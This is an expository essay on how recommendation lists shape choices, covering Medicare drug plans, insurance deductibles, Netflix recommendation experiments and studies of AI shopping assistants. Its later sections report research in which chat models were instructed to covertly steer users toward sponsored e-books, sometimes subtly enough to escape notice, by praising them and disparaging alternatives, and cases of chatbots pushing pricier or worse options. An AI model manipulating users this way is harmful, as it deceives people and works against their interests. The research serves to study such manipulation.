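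The standard model also underestimated how much students liked a good that was seldom shown. It rated this good far below the comparison good, although students liked it slightly better when they could choose it. An analyst who studied only sales could make the same mistake about a supplier that an AI assistant rarely lists.

The test shows that the method can separate attention from preference in real choices when its assumptions about attention are correct. They were correct here because the researchers generated the subsets with the alternative-specific model. The experiment doesn't show whether people comparing insurance plans at home form their consideration sets the same way.

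### Medicare Part D

Medicare is the United States' public health insurance programme for older people, and its Part D, created in 2006, covers prescription drugs. Members choose among competing plans and can switch once a year. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl studied 79,286 members' choices in 2008 and 2009. Members had about twelve plans to choose from on average, after the researchers excluded the smallest ones. They paid an average of $415 a year in premiums and $839 in other drug costs. In any given year, 93.7% kept their existing plan.

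These people might have stayed because they liked their plan, because switching was a nuisance, or because they never looked at the alternatives. Members' decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to rivals' premiums, which suggests that many never looked.

In the hybrid model, only 15% of members were awake in a given year. Awake members considered about seven plans. Across all members, the average was 1.97 plans, including the one they already had. Members were about ten times as likely to consider a plan if it covered the "donut hole", a gap in standard Part D coverage in which patients had to pay the full cost of their drugs.

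The two models give very different estimates of the trouble of switching plans, such as learning which drugs a new plan covers and rearranging deliveries. If everyone considered every plan, this trouble would have to be equivalent to losing $1,224 to explain why so few people switched, which is nearly as much as the average member's premiums and drug costs for a whole year. The hybrid model's estimate is $287, which is easier to believe.

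The difference matters for smart defaults, a policy that Handel and Kolstad proposed in 2015. The programme would automatically move members into a cheaper plan, but they could go back or choose another one. Nobody had tried this with these members, so Abaluck and Adams-Prassl simulated it. Their full-attention model predicts that everyone would return to their old plan, while the hybrid model predicts that nearly everyone would stay in the new one.

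| Prediction of the hybrid model | Move everyone to the cheapest plan | Move only those who would save about $300 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Members moved | 89% | 24% |
| Of those moved, share who stay in the new plan | 96% | 95% |
| Average gain per member | $46 | $114 |
| Average gain per person moved | about $52 | $479 |
| Average gain per member if the move makes everyone pay attention | −$25 | $63 |

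Moving everyone achieves little because the average saving, $286, is almost the same as the cost of getting used to a new plan. Many members would save less than this cost and end up worse off. Under the $300 threshold, these people stay in their current plans, so the average gain more than doubles even though far fewer people move.

The last row of the table is less intuitive because, in the simulation, members who start paying attention tend to leave the plan the programme picked for one that is worse for them. The figures don't account for the effort of paying attention, or for any changes insurers might make to their premiums or coverage in response to the policy.

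A smart default is in effect an option set with one item. Members would keep formal authority to choose any plan, but if the model is right, whoever set the default would have real authority over most outcomes. Only 4% would leave the new plan, and that low override rate would mostly reflect members not looking at other plans.

### Fewer assumptions and wider answers

The Medicare estimates depend on the hybrid model's assumptions about how people come to consider a plan. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, examined how much one can learn without most of these assumptions. They studied 111,890 American households that bought car collision insurance from one company between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a deductible (the part of a claim the customer pays) of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000.

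Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that each household considered at least three of the five deductibles, but made no assumption about which ones. They also allowed a household's tastes to affect which deductibles it considered, which the hybrid model rules out for tastes the analyst cannot observe. Any group of three or more deductibles must include at least one of the household's three favourites. So a household that chose $500 must have ranked it among its top three, though not necessarily first.

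This still excludes many possible explanations. If 65% of households chose the $500 deductible, at least 65% must have ranked it among their top three, so any distribution of tastes that implies a smaller share is wrong. The researchers applied such checks to different groups of deductibles, prices and accident risks, and kept every distribution that passed. This usually leaves a range of answers, which economists call partial identification.

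The main question was how much households dislike risk. Barseghyan and colleagues estimated that, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, the average household would pay between $62 and $307 on top of the expected loss of $100. The range shrinks under specific assumptions about how consideration sets form. If all sets of the same size are equally likely, it is $115 to $117. If each deductible has its own independent chance of being in the set, it is $211 to $216. These two ranges do not overlap, although they describe the same households. The $115 to $117 range is so narrow because of an assumption about sets that nobody had observed, and the researchers showed that the model based on this assumption is inconsistent with the data.

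The weaker assumptions still show that many households did not consider every option. The best evidence is the $200 deductible, which hardly any household should have chosen. At this company, lowering the deductible from $250 to $200 cost the same as lowering it from $200 to $100. Suppose each step costs $6 a year and the household has a 9% chance of a claim. The first step saves an average of $4.50 a year, which is less than its price, while the second saves $9. A household that doesn't mind risk would therefore prefer both $250 and $100 to $200. With other prices and risks, at least one of them is still better than $200, and the same is true for nearly any reasonable dislike of risk.

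Yet 15.2% of households chose $200, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. Standard models that assume households consider every deductible cannot produce this pattern, but it is easy to explain if many households did not consider $100 or $250. Barseghyan and colleagues further assume that the number of deductibles a household considers is unrelated to its dislike of risk, and conclude that at least 76% of households must then have considered fewer than five.

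The choices don't show why households considered only some of the deductibles. The researchers suggest that sales agents may have quoted different deductibles to different customers, or that some households ruled out high deductibles because they could not have found $1,000 after an accident. The insurance company's records would look the same whether an agent never mentioned the $100 deductible or mentioned it and the household ignored it, but the agent's list is responsible only in the first case.

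### When an AI makes the list

The insurance records didn't show which plans people considered, but researchers can observe which options an AI assistant presents. The company that runs the assistant can log every option set, and outsiders can send the assistant requests and record its answers. In *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets*, El Housni and Ibn Brahim (2026) sent such requests to study how AI models shortlist products. They collected 32,400 lists by asking models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank five out of ten phone chargers, robot vacuums or pet leashes for shoppers looking for a bargain, good value or a premium product.

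The researchers summarized the lists with a model that gives each product a weight. In the model, the AI picks its first product with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each later product the same way from those that remain. For groups of products that the researchers had held back, the product with the highest weight was the AI's first choice 78.8% of the time.

A fixed-length shortlist also breaks the independence assumption in the alternative-specific model, because each product on a list of five keeps another one off. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge that their method does not cover sets of a fixed number of top-ranked products. This matters less for the assistant's part of the process, since nobody has to infer the lists from sales.

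El Housni and Ibn Brahim simulated the customers in their study, so it does not show what people do with such lists. In the simulations, a retailer that ignored the AI's shortlisting when choosing which products to offer lost an average of 6% to 24% of its revenue if customers' tastes were unrelated to the AI's ranking, and 1% to 6% if their tastes matched it closely.

An assistant's answer needs to be recorded more than once, because the same request can produce different lists. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, call such a list a "generated set" and measure how often each brand appears on it across repeated requests. They asked six AI models for up to five brands in each of five product categories, 40 times per model and category. Even with 40 repetitions, a brand that a model names in 7% of its answers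 has about a one in twenty chance of never appearing.

For cordless drills, repeating the request made little difference. The same five brands (DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi) filled every list, so Craftsman, another established brand, never appeared. Changing the wording mattered much more. Craftsman appeared on 35.4% of the lists when Malthouse and colleagues described particular shoppers and their needs, such as an amateur who spends weekends on home projects, and on 81.3% when they borrowed language from Craftsman's own marketing. An auditor who sends only generic requests could therefore conclude that an assistant excludes a brand, even though it often recommends that brand to the people most likely to want it. The researchers switched off web search and gave the models no information about the user, so the lists in real conversations may differ from these.

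Even a perfect record of the option set does not show the consideration set, because people may skip some of the names on a list and may know of alternatives that it leaves out. Suppose an assistant names a product in half of its answers. If 70% of the people whose answer names the product seriously consider it, and 10% of the people whose answer leaves it out do too, then 40% of people consider it overall. If 75% of those people choose it, its share is 30%, as in the earlier example.

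If the assistant named the product to everyone, 52.5% would choose it, and if it never named it, 7.5% still would, so the effect of naming it is 45 percentage points. Suppose an analyst knows that the assistant names the product half the time and that its share is 30%. If the analyst treated the option set as the consideration set, they would conclude that 60% of people choose the product when they see it and nobody does otherwise, and would overestimate the effect at 60 points.

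The variation between answers could help measure this effect directly. If two people send the same request and only chance determines which answer names the product, comparing many such pairs works like a randomized trial. But few people send identical requests, and an answer that names a product usually also describes it, so some of the difference would come from what people learned about the product rather than from becoming aware of it. A company that runs its own assistant doesn't need identical requests because it can randomize the products itself, as Iannelli and Ai suggest.

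## Netflix: randomly changing what viewers are shown

Netflix's researchers have said since 2015 that about 80% of the hours people watch come from recommendations. But in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate that engagement would fall by only 16% if Netflix picked its recommendations at random, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 4% if it went back to an older personalized method.

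All four numbers could be right, because they measure different things. The 80% is the share of viewing that came from recommendations, with no comparison to what people would have watched without them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* that the system "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed" and that the other 20% comes from search. If search accounts for all the rest, the 80% must include the "Continue Watching" row, which lists programmes a member has already started. Someone who plays episode six of a series from that row would almost certainly have found it without the row. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) apply the same percentage to the nearly 97 billion hours watched in the first half of 2026, but they take it from the 2015 paper.

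The other three numbers each compare engagement under today's system with engagement under a named alternative. Engagement here means the probability that a user plays anything on a given day, not the hours they watch. In the random scenario, users still get as many recommendations as before and can still search. The "Continue Watching" row also stays, because Zielnicki and colleagues don't count it as a recommendation. The 16% is therefore the gain from choosing recommendations well instead of randomly, not the gain from having recommendations at all.

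The older method, matrix factorization, predicts what people will like from patterns in what many users have watched. Zielnicki and colleagues simulated a plain, untuned version that Netflix never ran, so the 4% may overstate how much the company has improved since 2015.

### Watching less and watching something else

Suppose 500 of 1,000 subscribers watch something on a given day. Random recommendations would reduce that number by 16%, to 420. At least 80 people would have stopped watching, but the 420 viewers might all be watching what they would have watched anyway, or might all have switched to something else.

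Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe such switching in Netflix's tests, which randomly assign members to different versions of the service. A change often leads members to watch more from the altered part of the page while their total viewing stays the same. Sometimes the altered part has taken viewing from the rest of Netflix. An analyst who looked only at total viewing would miss this shift.

The simulations by Zielnicki and colleagues give some evidence about which titles people would watch. Their measure of how concentrated viewing is, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of every title's share of viewing. If 100 titles had equal shares, the index would be 0.01. If Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone, the index would rise by 42.5%, as if viewing had narrowed from 100 equally popular titles to 70. With matrix factorization, it would rise by 37.5%, even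 though engagement would fall by only 4%. So in both cases a good deal of viewing would move from one title to another.

Random recommendations would lower the index by just 2.5%, but individual viewers could still change what they watch. The index depends on each title's share of viewing, so it could stay the same even if fans of crime dramas and fans of cooking shows swapped programmes.

### A bonus for being recommended

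To simulate these alternatives, Zielnicki and colleagues had to separate the effect of a recommendation from the taste that led Netflix to make it. They couldn't use price changes, as Abaluck and Adams-Prassl did with drug plans, because Netflix subscribers pay a flat fee and then watch whatever they like at no extra cost. They also didn't split the choice into two stages. In their model, a viewer chooses each day among all of the roughly 7,000 titles available in the United States, or watches nothing, and picks whichever option has the highest value:

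value of a title to a viewer = fit with the viewer's taste + bonus if Netflix recommends it + a random element

The model infers taste from viewing histories. It represents each title as a set of numbers, which end up similar for titles that appeal to the same people, and each viewer as a weighted summary of what they have watched so far. It placed the dating show *Love Is Blind* close to *Married at First Sight* and far from the action film *Faster*, without being given their genres. The bonus has four possible values, depending on where the title appears on the page, but is the same for every viewer.

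The difficulty in estimating the bonus is correlated demand again, because Netflix recommends titles that it expects people to like.

Netflix helps solve this problem because it adds some randomness to its recommendations to learn more about what people like, a practice called exploration. For example, among many pairs of viewers with the same history, chance might put a baking show near the top of the page for one member of each pair and leave it off the page for the other. If 6% of the first group watch the show and 2% of the second do, taste can't explain the difference, and the model attributes it to the bonus.

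Zielnicki and colleagues fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users in early 2025. Their data included recommendations that Netflix had not randomized on purpose, so they assumed that, among viewers who look alike in the data, any remaining differences in what Netflix recommends are unrelated to what those viewers want to watch. This is a stronger assumption than they would have needed with only randomized recommendations. If the recommender system used information that the model leaves out, the viewers who saw the baking show might have been keener on baking from the start, and the estimated bonus would be too large.

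### The salience experiment and diversion ratios

For this reason, the researchers checked the model against a separate randomized experiment. Netflix assigned users to a control group or to one of eight other groups of about one million people each. For five weeks, each of the eight groups saw more recommendations from one category, such as unscripted shows, films or titles in a particular language. Because a page has limited space, users in these groups also saw fewer recommendations for other titles.

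The experiment measured diversion ratios, which economists use to describe how people substitute one product for another. Suppose Netflix recommends documentaries more often to a random group, and the share of people who watch one on a given day rises from 10% to 12%. For any other option, the diversion ratio is:

diversion ratio = fall in the share choosing that option ÷ rise in the share choosing a documentary

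If documentary viewing rises by two percentage points and the share watching a particular comedy falls from 3% to 2.9%, the comedy's diversion ratio is 0.1 ÷ 2, or 5%. If the share watching nothing falls by half a point, the ratio for watching nothing is 25%. On balance, a quarter of the extra documentary viewing then comes from people who would otherwise have watched nothing, and three quarters replaces other titles, so total viewing rises by only half a point. The same arithmetic works when Netflix recommends a category less often, and the ratios then show where its viewers went.

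Comparing the randomized groups gives these ratios without a model of taste. Zielnicki and colleagues then fitted their model to the control group alone and used it to predict the ratios for the other eight groups. The predicted and actual ratios had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and the predictions accounted for 73% of the variation. Some of the error may have come from a second model, which they needed to predict which titles the recommender system would put on the page in each group.

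This is a demanding test, because the model had to predict what people would watch instead, without data from those groups. But the changes to the page were about as large as those in Netflix's routine experiments. Nobody saw a page of entirely random titles, so the 16% is an extrapolation well beyond the changes tested. The 4% is probably a safer estimate, since it involves replacing one personalized page with another.

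### Selection, exposure and targeting

The model can also estimate how much a recommendation does for a single title. Zielnicki and colleagues compare two probabilities of watching it on a given day. One is for targeted users, the people to whom Netflix actually recommends the title, when they get the recommendation. The other is for average users when they don't. They divide the gap between the two into three parts. Let *T* stand for targeted users and *A* for average users, with a 1 if they get the recommendation and a 0 if they don't:

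*T*₁ − *A*₀ = (*T*₀ − *A*₀) + (*A*₁ − *A*₀) + [(*T*₁ − *T*₀) − (*A*₁ − *A*₀)]

- Selection, *T*₀ − *A*₀, is how much likelier targeted users are to watch the title even without the recommendation.
- Exposure, *A*₁ − *A*₀, is the effect of recommending the title to an average user.
- Targeting, the part in square brackets, is how much larger the recommendation's effect is for targeted users than for average ones.

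For a typical recommended title, selection accounts for 51.3% of the gap, exposure for 6.8% and targeting for 41.9%. Exposure's share is small even though a recommendation roughly triples an average user's probability of watching the title, because the tripled probability is still very low.

Zielnicki and colleagues do not report how much of the viewing would have happened anyway, but these results allow a rough estimate. If 1 in 1,000 average users would watch a title on a given day without a recommendation and 3 in 1,000 would watch it with one, exposure accounts for 2 per 1,000. If that is 6.8% of the gap, the whole gap is about 29 per 1,000, of which selection is about 15 and targeting about 12.

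| Viewers per 1,000 users on a given day | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation | Effect of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average users | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Targeted users | 16 | 30 | 14 |

Of the 30 targeted users who watch the title, 16 would have watched it without the recommendation, so about half of targeted users' viewing of a recommended title would have happened anyway. This estimate is rough because it combines averages over titles that differ greatly in popularity. However, it would only fall from 53% to 52% if the recommendation quadrupled an average user's probability of watching instead of tripling it.

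The baseline is a page that lacks one recommendation and is otherwise much the same, as in Sharma and colleagues' estimate that at least 75% of clicks on Amazon's recommendations would probably have happened anyway. Their percentage covers clicks on recommendations, while the Netflix figure covers all viewing of the title by people who got the recommendation, including those who found it by searching.

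Half of this viewing can depend on the recommendation even if bad recommendations would cut Netflix's total viewing by only 16%, because many viewers can watch something else when a title disappears from the page. A recommendation can therefore strongly affect how much a title is watched and which title a viewer chooses, but have much less effect on whether the viewer watches Netflix that day.

The table also shows the estimated effect of leaving this title off the page. The title would lose about half of its viewing among the users Netflix would have targeted. Among average users, it would get a third of the viewing it would get with a recommendation.

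The model gives every viewer the same bonus, so it can't show that targeted users are unusually easy to influence. Their viewing rises by more percentage points mainly because they were already more likely to watch the title. In a logit model, for example, a bonus that triples a title's weight raises the probability of choosing it from 0.1% to 0.3% for one viewer and from 5% to 13.6% for another, gains of 0.2 and 8.6 percentage points. Proportionally, the recommendation raises viewing less for targeted users than for average ones. In the table, it slightly less than doubles targeted users' viewing.

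If some people trust Netflix's suggestions more than others, or respond to them only when they are bored, the division into three parts would be different. The salience experiment gives only limited reassurance because it compared the total viewing of each title across large groups, and a model can predict those totals correctly while misidentifying which people responded.

The sizes of the three parts also depend on the recommender system. Under random recommendations there is no selection or targeting, so nearly the whole gap is exposure. With matrix factorization, the three parts are about equal. Under the current system, targeting has the largest effect on moderately popular titles. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), hits such as *Stranger Things* need little extra promotion, and very obscure titles appeal to few people outside a specific audience. An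 estimate of how much recommendations determine viewing could therefore be high for one title and low for another on the same page.

### Awareness and information

The bonus could represent two effects. A recommendation might make viewers aware of a film they had never heard of, or it might convince viewers who already knew about the film that they would enjoy it. Zielnicki and colleagues assume the second effect is more important. They base this on an experiment on MovieLens, a free, noncommercial website that suggests films but doesn't stream them.

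Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated the two effects by randomizing films rather than people. For each user, they put the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings into groups of three with similar predictions, then randomly assigned one film from each group to each of three sets: recommendation, exposure-only and control. MovieLens recommended films only from the recommendation set, listing eight "top picks" on the user's home page. Exposure-only films appeared instead in a survey that asked users to guess how they would rate films they hadn't seen. The survey showed each film's title and poster without the site's predicted rating, so it drew attention to the film without recommending it. The control films got neither treatment. Each user had films in all three sets, so differences in how many films people watch could not distort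 the comparison.

The main analysis covers 1,006 users, who took part for up to about six months in 2021. MovieLens couldn't observe what they watched, so the researchers used two measures. The looser one counted any film that a user rated, while the stricter one required evidence that the user had watched it during the study, such as having earlier marked it as unseen. The table shows the results for groups of three in which MovieLens had recommended a film or asked about one.

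| Share of films watched | Control | Survey only | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser measure | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Stricter measure | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |

By the stricter measure, recommendations raised viewing by 2 points, of which only 0.2 came from drawing attention to a film. By the looser measure, attention accounted for 1.1 points out of 2.4, or nearly half. The stricter measure is more convincing because the survey also let users rate films they had seen long ago, which the looser measure would count as new viewing. But the large difference between the two shows how much the conclusion depends on a seemingly minor choice about the data.

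Other results suggest that recommendations did inform people. Recommending a film raised the probability that a user would open its details page or watch its trailer by 4.5 percentage points from a baseline of 1.2%, while including it in the survey had no such effect. Recommendations also made users more certain about how much they would like a film and moved their guesses closer to the site's prediction, but only if they had been quite uncertain before. On average across films, recommendations had no clear effect on these beliefs. Aridor and Kluver's team point out that this test is conservative, because a user whom a recommendation convinced to watch the film right away would not be asked about it again.

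The experiment may understate the importance of awareness for two reasons. First, a poster in a questionnaire is easier to forget than a film on the home page, which a user may see on several visits and can click on. Some of the difference between the survey and a recommendation may therefore come from more prominent exposure rather than from information. Second, the participants were keen film watchers who had each rated more than 100 films, so they had probably heard of many of the films already. The latest version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), still finds that information has the stronger influence, particularly among less experienced users.

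This distinction helps us judge who is making the decision. If recommendations work mainly through awareness, they should have little effect on someone who already knows all the options, and a longer list would help everyone else. If they work mainly through information, even that person may follow the system's opinion of which option is best. In the earlier example, a manager who knew all forty suppliers by name could still choose Supplier A because the assistant had recommended it.

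### The holdback test

The 16%, 12% and 4% come from simulations. Netflix also measures its progress directly with holdback tests, in which a small random group of subscribers keeps an old version of the recommender system while everyone else gets the updates. Aridor and colleagues report one such test in the paper that repeats the 80% figure, covering 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025.

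Subscribers with the updated system watched 0.37% more hours than those with the frozen one and played something on 0.21% more days. These effects are small because the baseline is Netflix as it was when the test began. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that going back to matrix factorization would change the number of days with a play by 4%, about 20 times as much.

The updates changed what people watched more than how much they watched. The number of different titles per subscriber rose by 1.2%. Recommendations shifted from the most popular 5% of titles toward moderately popular ones, and viewing shifted the same way, but much less. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Recommendations evidently did not fully determine what viewers watched, and some viewers may have searched for the hits that had become less prominent.

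The share of plays that came from recommendations was 0.5% higher, in relative terms, than in the frozen group. This measure is narrower than the one used for the older 80% figure, because it covers only the first play of each visit and counts resumed programmes separately. The researchers don't publish the share itself, which would help check the 80% figure.

By Netflix's measures, subscribers with the updated system also found more to enjoy. They watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if the title was shorter. But these titles were a slightly smaller share of all those they started, and the share of titles they gave a thumbs up also fell slightly, although the ratio of positive to negative ratings showed no change. One explanation is that the updates led people to try some titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that these were, on average, less satisfying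 than their usual choices.

Netflix staff wrote both of the recent Netflix studies, although Aridor worked on the first as a paid contractor. The company benefits if people believe its recommendations are valuable, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt claimed in 2015 that personalization and recommendations saved it more than $1 billion a year. It also needs accurate estimates to decide which titles to buy, and the researchers describe their methods in some detail. But Zielnicki and colleagues keep their estimates of how much viewing particular titles add confidential, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiments.

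Even with perfect data, it would be hard to predict how viewers would react to a much worse system over a long period. Zielnicki and colleagues' bonus reflects people's current trust in Netflix's recommendations. After a few weeks of random suggestions, they might stop looking at the page, and the bonus would shrink. The researchers therefore think the true losses would probably be larger than they estimated. However, people might also learn to search more or ask their friends what to watch, as Sharma and colleagues expect Amazon's customers would, which would reduce the losses. The holdback test can't show how viewers would react, because the frozen system was only slightly worse than the updated one and gave subscribers little reason to change their habits.

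## An e-book shop with a chat assistant: promoting randomly chosen options

Netflix mostly recommends titles it expects people to like, so its researchers needed a model to separate the effect of a recommendation from viewers' tastes. Experimenters who run their own shop can avoid this problem by picking the promoted product at random. In this method, called option insertion, the experimenter places or promotes an option and counts how often people take it.

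Suppose a shop shows each customer five novels and promotes one at random, and that each customer would have bought one of the five without the promotion. The shop will promote that novel 20% of the time, however strong the customer's tastes. If customers buy the promoted novel 30% of the time, their tastes can't explain the extra ten percentage points, because on average the promoted novel suits them no better than the other four.

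A shop can promote a product by adding it to the option set, by moving it up the list, or by arguing for it. Advertising in chat assistants could involve all three. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how language models behave when a company's interests conflict with the user's. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of cases, and GPT 5.1 disrupted a purchase by bringing up sponsored options in 94% of cases. These tests don't show how people respond to such promotion.

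### The experiment

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the response of 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. The software randomly made a fifth of the books it displayed "sponsored". Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

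- Search placement: a search page showed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top.
- Chat placement: an AI assistant showed five books per request, with the sponsored one first, and the shop displayed the catalogue's own descriptions.
- Persuasion: the layout was the same, but the assistant wrote the descriptions. Its instructions were to push people strongly toward the sponsored book without mentioning the sponsorship.
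- Labelled persuasion: the assistant also pushed the sponsored book, but the researchers warned participants beforehand and the book carried a "Sponsored" label.
- Concealed persuasion: the assistant had instructions to persuade people so subtly that they would not notice any bias.

Each person in the chat versions talked to one of five leading models of the time, again chosen at random. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2).

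The assistant always retrieved the five books that best matched the request, and the sponsored book was one of them. The assistant could therefore promote a book by moving it up the list or arguing for it, but not by adding it. Participants could choose only from books they had seen, so the effect of being on the list can be calculated directly. If someone sees a single list of five, each book on it has a 20% chance of being chosen on average, and the thousands of others have no chance.

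The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book, along with two estimates of the promotion's influence based on the 20% chance rate.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Minimum share of choices changed | Share of people steered, if steering is all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 6.8% | 8.5% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 41.2% | 51.5% |
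| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.5% | 44.4% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 20.7% | 25.9% |

The rate for search placement is close enough to 20% that the difference could be due to chance. Putting a book first in the chat raised its rate to 6.8 points above the chance rate, and arguing for it added another 34.4 points, so in this shop the assistant's arguments had a much larger effect than the order of the list.

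The label seems to have had little effect, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Persuasion was 5.7 points lower with the label, a result compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. Salvi and colleagues also tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison relies on the two groups of recruits being alike.

The five models did not differ significantly either. But only about 80 people used each model in each version, and under open persuasion the rates ranged from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment shows that all five could steer people, but it was too small to tell whether some were much better at it.

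### From 61.2% to the share of changed choices

The 41.2% is the difference between 61.2% and the 20% who would have chosen the sponsored book if the same assistant had offered the same books without promoting any. Nobody in the experiment used that version of the shop, but the 20% is guaranteed because the sponsored book was chosen at random, as with the novels. The calculation doesn't depend on assumptions about people's tastes or how persuasion works. Its main uncertainty comes from the limited number of participants, which gives a range of about 36% to 46%.

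As with the supplier list, this is only a minimum, because the hard sell may also have put some people off the sponsored book or moved them from one unsponsored book to another. Under the earlier formula, up to 81.2% of people could have switched to or from the sponsored book, but only if the hard sell put off everyone who would otherwise have chosen it.

The 51.5% answers a different question, namely how many people the assistant could steer. It requires a strong assumption, that each person either takes the sponsored book whatever it is or ignores the promotion completely. Let *s* be the share of people who always take it. The others still choose it a fifth of the time by coincidence, so:

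*s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*) = 0.612

This gives *s* = 0.412 ÷ 0.8, or 51.5%. A fifth of the people steered would have picked the sponsored book anyway, so steering 51.5% of people changes only 41.2% of choices.

Real people are unlikely to divide so neatly. Suppose instead that everyone takes the sponsored book if it is among their three favourites on the list of five, and otherwise picks their favourite. They would choose the sponsored book 60% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. In this population, the assistant can influence everyone, but nobody chooses a book they rank fourth or fifth.

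One choice per person can't distinguish the two populations. If each participant made ten choices with different sponsored books, about half of the first population would take the sponsored book every time, while nearly everyone in the second would take it sometimes but not always.

The difference matters because an assistant that can only move people between books they like does less damage than one that can sell them anything. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested more directly whether a chatbot can lead people to a worse option. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by over 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse one, the share choosing the better fund fell by almost 30 points. So at least some people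 will follow an assistant to a clearly worse option. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice did not weaken its influence, which makes the small effect of the "Sponsored" label easier to believe.

### How the assistants argued, and who noticed

Salvi and colleagues compared the descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books within each conversation. Under open persuasion, the assistants used superlatives or emotional language for nearly all sponsored books and almost no unsponsored ones. They were also much more likely to connect a sponsored book to the person's stated tastes. They rarely made outright false claims in its favour.

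The assistants also made the other books look worse. They added warnings or reservations to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones, and often gave unsponsored books only a flat line or two. On average, the description of a sponsored book was 67 words longer. These reservations and flat descriptions predicted people's choices better than praise did. However, the researchers did not randomize the tactics, so an assistant may have used more reservations with people who were already easier to persuade. The researchers also had hardly any conversations without praise for sponsored books to use as a comparison.

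After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who had noticed bias identified the books they thought the system favoured.

| Version of the shop | Reported bias | Accuracy among those who reported it | Overall detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
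| Labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Accuracy measures what share of the books a person pointed out were sponsored, and the overall score gives a zero to everyone who reported no bias. Most people who noticed open persuasion could identify the right book, but more than three quarters did not report noticing anything. Concealment roughly halved the overall score but also reduced persuasion by 20.5 points.

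The 35.1% for the labelled version may understate how many people noticed the label. The question was about bias, and someone who had seen the word "Sponsored" might have regarded the book as an open advertisement. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to the assistant's arguments. Asking participants directly which books were sponsored would have helped to show whether they had noticed it.

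### A book or a dollar

Participants then chose between keeping their book and receiving one dollar. The researchers later told them the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again.

| Version of the shop | Kept the book at first | Kept the book after the explanation | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
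| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

The initial differences between versions were not significant. Salvi and colleagues argue that if the assistant had only pressured people into a superficial choice, more of them would have taken the money. They conclude that the assistant really convinced people, and that most of this conviction remained after the explanation.

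But keeping the book shows only that a person values it at more than a dollar. They might still have been happier with a different novel. Nobody had the option to swap the book for another on the list, which would have shown whether they endorsed their choice.

The percentages also cover everyone who used each version of the shop, including people who chose unsponsored books. The 37.6% for open persuasion could arise if 31% of people who chose a sponsored book kept it and 48% of the others kept theirs. The overall rate would then hide a lot of regret among the people the assistant had steered.

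The 5.2-point fall after the explanation is also larger than it seems, because most participants had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. In the persuasion group, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book, or about one in six, now took the money, compared with 10 of 133 in the search placement group. A few people in each group switched the other way. Even those who kept the book a second time may have been relying on the assistant's account of it, since knowing that a book was sponsored isn't enough to judge whether the praise was fair or what the other four were like.

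Two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so most of them can't have cared much which book they chose. People may be easier to steer when so little is at stake, and the 61.2% could be lower for a laptop or a pension. It could be higher with a real advertiser, because the researchers promoted books at random and an advertiser would promote each book to the people most likely to want it.

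A stronger test of endorsement would offer people the whole list again after the explanation, with neutral descriptions. Researchers could also find out what people want before the system can influence them. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, records participants' preferences first and then gives them choices with personalized recommendations. A researcher can then check whether a recommendation moved someone toward or away from what they had said they wanted.

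### Options that change how people see the others

An inserted option can affect which of the other options people choose, even if nobody takes it, so counting how often people take it doesn't measure all of its influence.

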